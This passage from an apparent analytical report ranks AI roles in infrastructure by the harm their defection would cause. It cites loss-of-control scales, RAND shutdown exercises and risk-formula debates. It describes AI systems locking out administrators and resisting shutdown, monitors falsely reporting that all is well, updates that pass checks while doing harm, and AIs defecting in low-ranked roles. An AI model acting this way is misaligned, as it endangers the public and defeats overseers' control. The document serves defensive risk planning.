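For each pair of other points, j and k, mⱼₖ(i) is the part of the maximum flow between them that passes through i. Unlike ordinary betweenness, flow betweenness also counts routes longer than the shortest one, which matters because controlling a chokepoint gives little power over people who can go another way.

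AI systems could come to hold similar positions by screening payments, routing messages or controlling who can log in to which systems. The score can show that a lot passes through such a role, but not whether the AI can read the traffic or block a single customer, which depends on its permissions. Its power is also less secure than that of the United States and the European Union, which had legal authority behind them. An AI system keeps its position only as long as people leave it there, which depends partly on how disruptive and expensive it would be to remove.

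### How far disruption goes toward catastrophe

Stix and colleagues, whose framework helped structure the inventory, also developed a scale for loss of control over AI, based on severity and persistence. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm it has already set in motion. *Deviations* cause limited harm and are easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. *Strict* loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

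Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see where the literature falls on this scale, and found 40 scenarios that fit one of the main definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of those were bounded, including both scenarios about disrupted infrastructure. The other four were strict, and all were about extinction. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, which severely slows hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, although the AI resists and recovery is slow.

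The classification fits the idea that disruption alone usually leads to something recoverable, but it is weak evidence for it. It describes what people have written, and Stix and colleagues note that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is so easy to estimate. They also used the same economic estimate for both severity and persistence:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars)/log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

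Stix and colleagues set the top of the scale at $550 trillion, which is the larger number in the formula. Deviations end at about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The CrowdStrike outage cost large American companies about $5.4 billion, so it would score 66 for both severity and persistence, even though nearly all the affected computers were working again within a week. An AI system that quietly took over a government's decisions without hurting the economy would score close to zero on both. Human disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their future, is the outcome an outage ranking is most likely to miss, but they left it out because it was too uncertain for their method.

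Sienicki and Sienicki examine how AI might lead to any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilization cannot recover, or a permanent loss of meaningful human influence. They argue that widespread infrastructure failure does not by itself establish any of them. People live in many different places and circumstances, and some would probably adapt. Even a failure to recover within several years would not prove that recovery was impossible. Anyone who claims that a blackout could end civilization therefore has to explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

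They separate the steps with an equation. If C is a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilization, E is any of the permanent outcomes, and Q is the chance of avoiding all of them after such a catastrophe, then:

P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and a 1% chance that a catastrophe would lead to a permanent loss. Together these add 0.1 percentage points to the total risk of a permanent loss. A 1% chance of losing control permanently without any catastrophe would add ten times as much. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates. But an outage ranking mainly covers roles that affect the chance of a catastrophe, P(C), so it could be accurate and still leave out most of the risk of a permanent loss.

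In Christiano's February 2023 talk, an audience member asked whether people weren't already in this position, since a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid failed. Christiano thought that was plausible but said that what matters is which class of systems could fail together and how capable they are. Christiano thought humanity would probably have been fine if every system trained with deep learning had turned against people at that time, when AI systems held far fewer roles. In the talk, Christiano assumes a later world in which they also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, most law enforcement and any fighting in a war. People trying to recover in that world would need the cooperation of the systems that had caused the problem.

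### When switching off costs too much

A temporary loss of control might last if ending it would do too much harm. An organization can have the legal authority to shut an AI system down, and physical access to the machines, but no workable way to keep its services going afterward. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a barrier to shutdown that leaves formal authority intact.

Outage models are useful here because the harm from switching off an AI system comes largely from the outage that follows. If the fallback time is three weeks and the tanks hold two days of water, switching off the invented country's pump agents could leave it without water for 19 days. Suppose officials suspect that the agents are defecting, and believe that leaving defecting agents in place would do as much harm as 60 days without water. If they compare expected losses, they should switch the agents off only if they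 think the chance of defection is above 19/60, or about 32%.

If trained staff could take over in three days instead, switching the system off would mean one day without water, and officials should act on a suspicion of about 2%. Shortening the fallback time therefore limits the damage from an outage and also lets officials act on much weaker evidence, which matters most when a system is good at hiding what it does.

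Officials would probably also struggle to carry out a large shutdown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND in which participants played members of the US National Security Council. They faced a large cyberattack, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's digital systems. In every exercise, participants wanted to shut down only the systems most at risk. They judged the government's ability to do this poor, partly because many private companies, some of them abroad, would have to cooperate. They also didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or how much economic and social harm their emergency measures would cause.

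Each exercise lasted two hours, and the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread widely, so the exercises provide little evidence of how likely such a crisis is. But the participants included current and former senior officials, and they asked what to disconnect and what harm that would cause. A dependency map and an inventory of AI roles could help answer those questions beforehand.

Dependence doesn't make a loss of control permanent. A country that needs AI agents to run its water pumps this month could leave them in place while it trains staff over the next year. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures to make a shutdown less disruptive, and people can do all of this as long as they can see the problem and decide for themselves. Dependence is more worrying when AI systems also advise on whether to train the staff,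 write the reports on how the agents are performing, or guard the machines they run on. A loss of control would probably last only if AI systems held some of these roles as well as running the water supply.

### Military and AI research roles

Stix and colleagues name three settings where a malfunction could be especially dangerous: critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. A ranking based on outages suits infrastructure but is likely to underrate the danger in the other two.

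If an AI system that coordinates military units stopped working in peacetime, few civilians would notice, so it would score low in almost any model of lost services. But a system that could direct those units, or make them ignore an order, might be able to prevent people from undoing what other AI systems had done. Stix and colleagues think that some military roles, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should never go to AI, regardless of the benefits or safeguards.

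An AI research role would score even lower. If a system that helps to train new models stopped for a month, no one would lose water or electricity, and the main effect would be a delay. But it might be able to influence how the next model behaves. In the earlier example, five of the 20 roles in the inventory used Model A. A system that helps to train Model A's successor has a settings link to all five, and to any others that the successor takes on later. Its leverage should reflect the harm that all those roles could do together, reduced by however much independent testing would catch.

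The same reasoning applies to AI systems that monitor other AI systems. If a monitor goes down, it does no harm on the first day, and if people notice, they can pause the systems it was checking. A monitor that kept running and falsely reported that all was well would be much worse, because people would go on trusting every system it was supposed to check.

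## A full ranking worked through, and how to check one

The inoperability model showed how far a loss in each sector of the invented country would spread. To rank the country's AI roles, analysts also need to know how much direct loss an AI in each role could cause by defecting. Suppose engineers supply estimates for five roles. The grid adviser recommends which power lines to switch, the network agent routes telephone and internet traffic, the payments agent approves transfers, and the water scheduler decides when the pumps run. The update agent writes updates for control software that all four sectors use.

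### Five roles and two orders

| Role | Direct loss | Total effect | Fallback time | Total effect × hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid adviser | 0.05 of electricity | 0.149 | 24 hours | 3.6 |
| Network agent | 0.10 of communications | 0.233 | 24 hours | 5.6 |
| Payments agent | 0.30 of payments | 0.300 | 6 hours | 1.8 |
| Water scheduler | 0.10 of water | 0.130 | 12 hours | 1.6 |
| Update agent | 0.05 of all four | 0.380 | 48 hours | 18.3 |

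The total effect is the direct loss multiplied by the sector's total from the earlier calculation, which was 2.98 for electricity, 2.33 for communications, 1.30 for water and 1.00 for payments. The update agent's effect is the sum of its effects through all four sectors.

Electricity spreads more harm than any other sector, but the AI role in that sector, the grid adviser, ranks only fourth. It would have to remove about 10% of the electricity supply, twice the engineers' estimate, to match the payments agent. The update agent ranks first but belongs to no sector, so an analyst who worked through the sectors one at a time might never have listed it.

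The total effect is the size of the loss at any one moment. Multiplying it by the fallback time gives a rough measure of the whole loss in sector-hours, where one sector-hour is the complete loss of one sector for an hour. This assumes that people notice the defection immediately and that the loss stays at its full level until they take over.

The order is now update, network, grid, payments, water. The payments agent falls from second to fourth because people can replace it in six hours. The grid adviser rises to third, but only because operators here rely on it more than they did in the inventory example, where its fallback time was two hours. With a two-hour fallback time here, it would score 0.3 and come last.

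*Kendall's tau* measures how well two orders agree. It considers every pair of items and compares the number of pairs that both orders rank the same way with the number that they rank in opposite ways:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders)/(all pairs)

Kendall's tau is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Five roles make ten pairs, and the two orders differ on two of them (payments against network, and payments against grid), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A random shuffle of five roles would score at least 0.6 about 12% of the time, so the agreement is weaker than it may sound. Tau also gives a swap at the top of the list the same weight as one at the bottom, although people deciding which role to protect first would care much more about the top.

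### How much the order depends on the inputs

The engineers' estimates could easily be wrong by half. In *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods*, Sprintson and Oughton (2026) estimated the economic losses from three large American blackouts with several models, including the inoperability model. They measured the initial disruption in three ways: the number of households without power, the electricity lost, and satellite images of lights at night. The average estimates were between $2.27 billion and $3.24 billion per blackout, but the choice of measurement could change an estimate by up to 52.8% of the average. Engineers estimating the disruption an AI system could cause by defecting would usually have no records like those from past blackouts.

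A simple test is to halve one role's direct loss and rank the roles again, then do the same with that loss raised by half, and repeat for every role. *CAPE* (2026), a method for deciding which software flaws to fix first, applies the same test to the weights in its scoring formula. Across 30 cases, the median tau was at least 0.93 whichever weight changed. But halving the weight on either centrality or how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw pushed tau below 0.90 in more than a third of the cases. The test therefore also shows which inputs need the most care.

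For the five roles, the ten tests of total effect give a median tau of 0.8 and a minimum of 0.6. The update agent stays first in eight of them, but halving its own direct loss drops it to third. The update, payments and network agents are the top three in nine of the ten. When the score includes fallback time, the update agent comes first every time.

Larger errors would change most of the first ranking. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10, or even more, is not unusual in mature risk assessments. The largest total effect in the table is only 2.9 times the smallest, so a threefold error could put the water scheduler above the update agent. With fallback times included, the ratio between them rises to nearly 12, which is much harder to attribute to estimation error.

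Some inputs are choices that measurement can't settle. The table weights all four sectors equally, but if water counts more than about 2.6 times as much as each of the others, the water scheduler rises from last to second on total effect. The choice of period also matters. During the first six hours, while phone networks run on batteries and water companies draw on full tanks, the update agent's total effect is only 0.270, so the payments agent ranks first.

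The choice of method can matter at least as much. *The Multiple Instances of Node Centrality and their Implications on the Vulnerability* (2013) ranked the points in real internet providers' networks by several centrality measures. On one dataset, the average tau was 0.96 for one pair of measures and 0.22 for another pair. An analyst who varied only the inputs could get a very stable ranking from one measure without learning that another reasonable measure would give a different ranking.

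### Grouping the roles by model

Suppose the grid adviser, payments agent and update agent all run on Model A, and the other two run on Model B. If Model A defected everywhere, the total effect would be 0.83, compared with 0.36 for Model B. Here are four ways to divide the roles:

| Roles on Model A | Total effect: A | Total effect: B | Sector-hours: A | Sector-hours: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, payments, update | 0.83 | 0.36 | 23.6 | 7.1 |
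| Grid, payments | 0.45 | 0.74 | 5.4 | 25.4 |
| Grid, payments, water | 0.58 | 0.61 | 6.9 | 23.8 |
| Update only | 0.38 | 0.81 | 18.3 | 12.5 |

Moving the update agent to Model B reduces the worst total effect from 0.83 to 0.74. Moving the water scheduler to Model A as well reduces it to 0.61, the lowest possible with two models. But moving the update agent makes the worst case slightly worse in sector-hours, and by that measure the best option is to give the update agent its own model. People who haven't decided whether they care more about the depth of a crisis or its total disruption could use these results to justify opposite purchases.

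These sums also leave out thresholds. Suppose the invented country's grid collapses if it loses more than 12% of its output. Including the effects of other sectors' losses on the grid, the grid adviser's defection alone would reduce its output by 5.8%, and the update agent's alone by 7.7%. Under the original arrangement both would defect together, and the 13.5% loss would black out the whole country. With the update agent on Model B, the largest loss would be 11.3%, and the grid would not collapse. The move would therefore prevent a national blackout, even though it lowers the figure in the table only from 0.83 to 0.74.

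The roles may also serve as each other's backups. Operators who take over from the grid adviser have to telephone the people at the substations, so they might need much longer than 24 hours if the network agent had defected too. Adding the two separate scores would leave out this extra time.

The table leaves out control. An update agent that kept every service running while it gave itself access to more equipment would have a direct loss of zero in all four sectors, so it would rank last.

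### Whether to multiply by the chance of defection

Leverage leaves out how likely a system is to defect. The obvious way to include it is to multiply each score by a probability, as the US government has done for terrorism with the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm it would then do.

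Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that this formula can undermine the decisions it is meant to guide. The three factors may be correlated, the risks of separate targets don't simply add up, and the scores don't show how best to divide a budget. The numbers are also subjective and ambiguous. Cox preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense and chooses a defense accordingly. The earlier problem of which of the town's five roles to protect was a small example of this approach.

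Correlation is probably the most serious of these problems for AI roles, because Christiano expects systems to defect when they have the most to gain. Suppose half of all weeks are quiet and half are tense. In one role, defection would do 1 unit of harm in a quiet week and 20 in a tense one. The system never defects in quiet weeks and has a 2% chance of defecting in each tense week. Its average chance of defecting is 1% and the average harm is 10.5 units, so multiplying the averages gives 0.105. The true expected harm is half of 2% × 20, or 0.2. A system in another role that always had a 1% chance of doing 12 units of harm would score 0.12, so the formula would rank the two roles in the wrong order.

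The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, took a middle position. Its committee found the three factors suitable for breaking risk into parts, and judged the Department of Homeland Security's natural hazard models near the state of the art. But it concluded that multiplying the factors is not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk. An analyst could in principle allow for the correlations by using conditional probabilities. Feedback is harder to represent, because a new defense changes what attackers choose to do. The committee also reported that FEMA had cut the weight on threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some of its grant formulas, so that the results would depend less on assumptions about attackers.

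*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) makes the best case for using probabilities, in response to similar criticism in an earlier National Research Council report. It calls expected loss a useful first-order indicator and notes that experts find it easier to judge which of two attacks is more likely than to give either one an absolute probability. Analysts can then reassess the probabilities after each new defense.

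Ezell and colleagues also argued that using words instead of numbers still requires judging how likely an event is. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of the officials who wrote it had meant a 65 percent chance, while the State Department had understood a much lower one. When the official asked the coauthors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. A warning that an AI system "might well" defect would be no clearer.

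Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an opponent who knows about a risk estimate can make it wrong. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting them to be heavily defended, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail, so the third becomes the most likely. If the attacker instead tries whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, the experts' top prediction will come true even if they picked it at random.

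Secret estimates can mislead too if the attacker knows more than the defender. In another example, one plan has a 60% chance of succeeding and another has 30%, and either could kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan by 90%, or the deaths from both by 80%. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether the 60% plan will work, and switch if it won't, dividing the defense saves 576,000 lives on average and concentrating on that plan saves 540,000, even though the defender's estimates seem to favor concentrating. Brown and Cox recommend considering every probability consistent with what the defender knows, and choosing the defense whose worst expected result is least bad.

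In the exchange that followed, a critic complained that nobody had shown these toy examples would scale up to real risk analysis. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one small example is enough to disprove a general claim. That is correct, but a small example can't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice. The five invented AI roles have the same limitation. Brown and Cox, who both worked on the study of the Soviet railways, also recommend the kind of model they build themselves.

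Their objections seem stronger for AI defection than for terrorism. An AI system has information about its role that its supervisors may lack, such as which of its mistakes they usually catch. If it could read the ranking, it might prefer to defect in a role ranked just too low for people to take precautions. Analysts should therefore keep the ranking from the AI systems in the ranked roles, and inspect some low-ranked roles at random.

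Some decisions, such as how to divide money between AI defection and floods, still need a probability. For ranking roles, it is safer to leave probability out of the score and report how large a difference in probability would change the order. On total effect, the payments agent would rank first if it were more than 1.27 times as likely to defect as the update agent. With fallback times included, the network agent would have to be more than 3.3 times as likely. These comparisons use the relative judgments that Ezell and colleagues think experts can make, and a reader who disagrees can see whether the disagreement would change the order.

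### Four views of vulnerability

Alderson (2024), in *Rethinking Vulnerability and Resilience for Critical Infrastructure*, described four ways of looking for weaknesses, each with its own blind spots:

- *Reliability* analysis looks for parts that are likely to fail by themselves, using records of past failures. These records become a poor guide when the system or its surroundings change.
- *Risk* analysis looks for events that are both likely and harmful. Somebody has to think of the events first.
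- *Worst-case* analysis looks for the losses that would do most damage, however unlikely they are. It depends on having the right measure of damage, and it ignores lesser failures.
- *Safety* analysis looks for harm that a system causes while working as its designers intended. Such harm rarely has a single root cause, so it is difficult to turn the findings into simple recommendations.

These methods can give different answers even for a very small system. Eisenberg and Alderson, in *Operational Energy Vulnerability and Resilience*, describe a fuel network with two pumping stations on the coast, pipelines more than 30 years old, and one terminal that distributes the fuel. Reliability analysis might identify the pipelines as the problem because of their age, and risk analysis might identify the pumping stations because a storm could flood them. Worst-case analysis would identify the terminal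 because it is the only part without a spare. All three answers are valid, so an owner who used only one method would probably fix one problem and miss the other two.

An analyst needs at least worst-case analysis and safety analysis to study defection, which does not fit neatly into any one of the four views. Alderson treats worst-case analysis as a way to study threats from outside a system that otherwise works as intended, and safety analysis as a way to study flaws inside it. A defecting AI chooses its moment as an attacker would, but it is already part of the system and has legitimate access. For the update agent, an analyst would use worst-case analysis to find which services could fail together, and safety analysis to find how an update could pass every required check and still do harm. Reliability and risk analysis are less useful for defection itself, but they help to estimate whether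 the backup generators will start and whether a storm might make defection more harmful in an already bad week.

In the 2024 talk, Alderson also argued that the larger plan of mapping infrastructure, modeling it and fixing its weaknesses is not working, because nobody will ever know a whole system, its dependencies keep changing, and some of them stay hidden until it fails. Better forecasts don't solve the problem either. Meteorologists forecast the American freeze of February 2021, in some cases nearly three weeks ahead, but about 4 million homes still lost power, heat or water at some point. Alderson would put more effort into the ability to adapt to problems nobody can specify in advance.

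Examples like these show that planning is incomplete, but not that people would have done as well without it. They are a good reason not to spend the whole budget on the roles at the top of a ranking. Some of it could go to measures that would help no matter which AI system defected, such as training staff to take over several kinds of work.

### A checklist for someone else's ranking

1. Does the ranking state which outcome it measures? Lives, money and lost service can give different orders. *Reviewing qualitative research approaches in the context of critical infrastructure resilience* describes a study of hurricanes in Virginia that used both inoperability and economic loss to decide which sectors should have priority.
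2. Does it rank roles and not sectors? An entry for "AI in electricity" would be too broad to act on.
3. Does it record which model each role uses? If some suppliers won't say, the analysts should show how much the answer could matter.
4. Did the analysts test sets of roles as well as single ones? Eisenberg and Alderson note that American regulations require power systems to withstand the loss of any one component, but not of any two. An operator's assurance that the grid is secure may therefore say nothing about two systems defecting together.
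5. Did they vary the inputs, and by how much? *Towards quantification of incompleteness in the pairwise comparisons method* (2018) points out that "a small change in input" has no obvious meaning, so whoever runs the test has to choose one. A claim that the order is "robust" means little without the size of the changes.
6. Has anyone exercised the fallback? Alderson observes that an emergency generator is no help to people who have no fuel for it, haven't maintained it or don't know how to use it. A fallback time that comes from a written plan is a guess until staff have done the work without the AI system.
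7. Does the ranking consider control? One warning sign is a system that trains or monitors other AI systems sitting near the bottom.
8. Does it use broad tiers where the order is unstable? Among the five roles, the update agent comes first in both orders and the water scheduler comes last, so each could have its own tier, with the other three together in the middle. The water scheduler's tier would still need a note that it could move up to second if people gave more weight to water.
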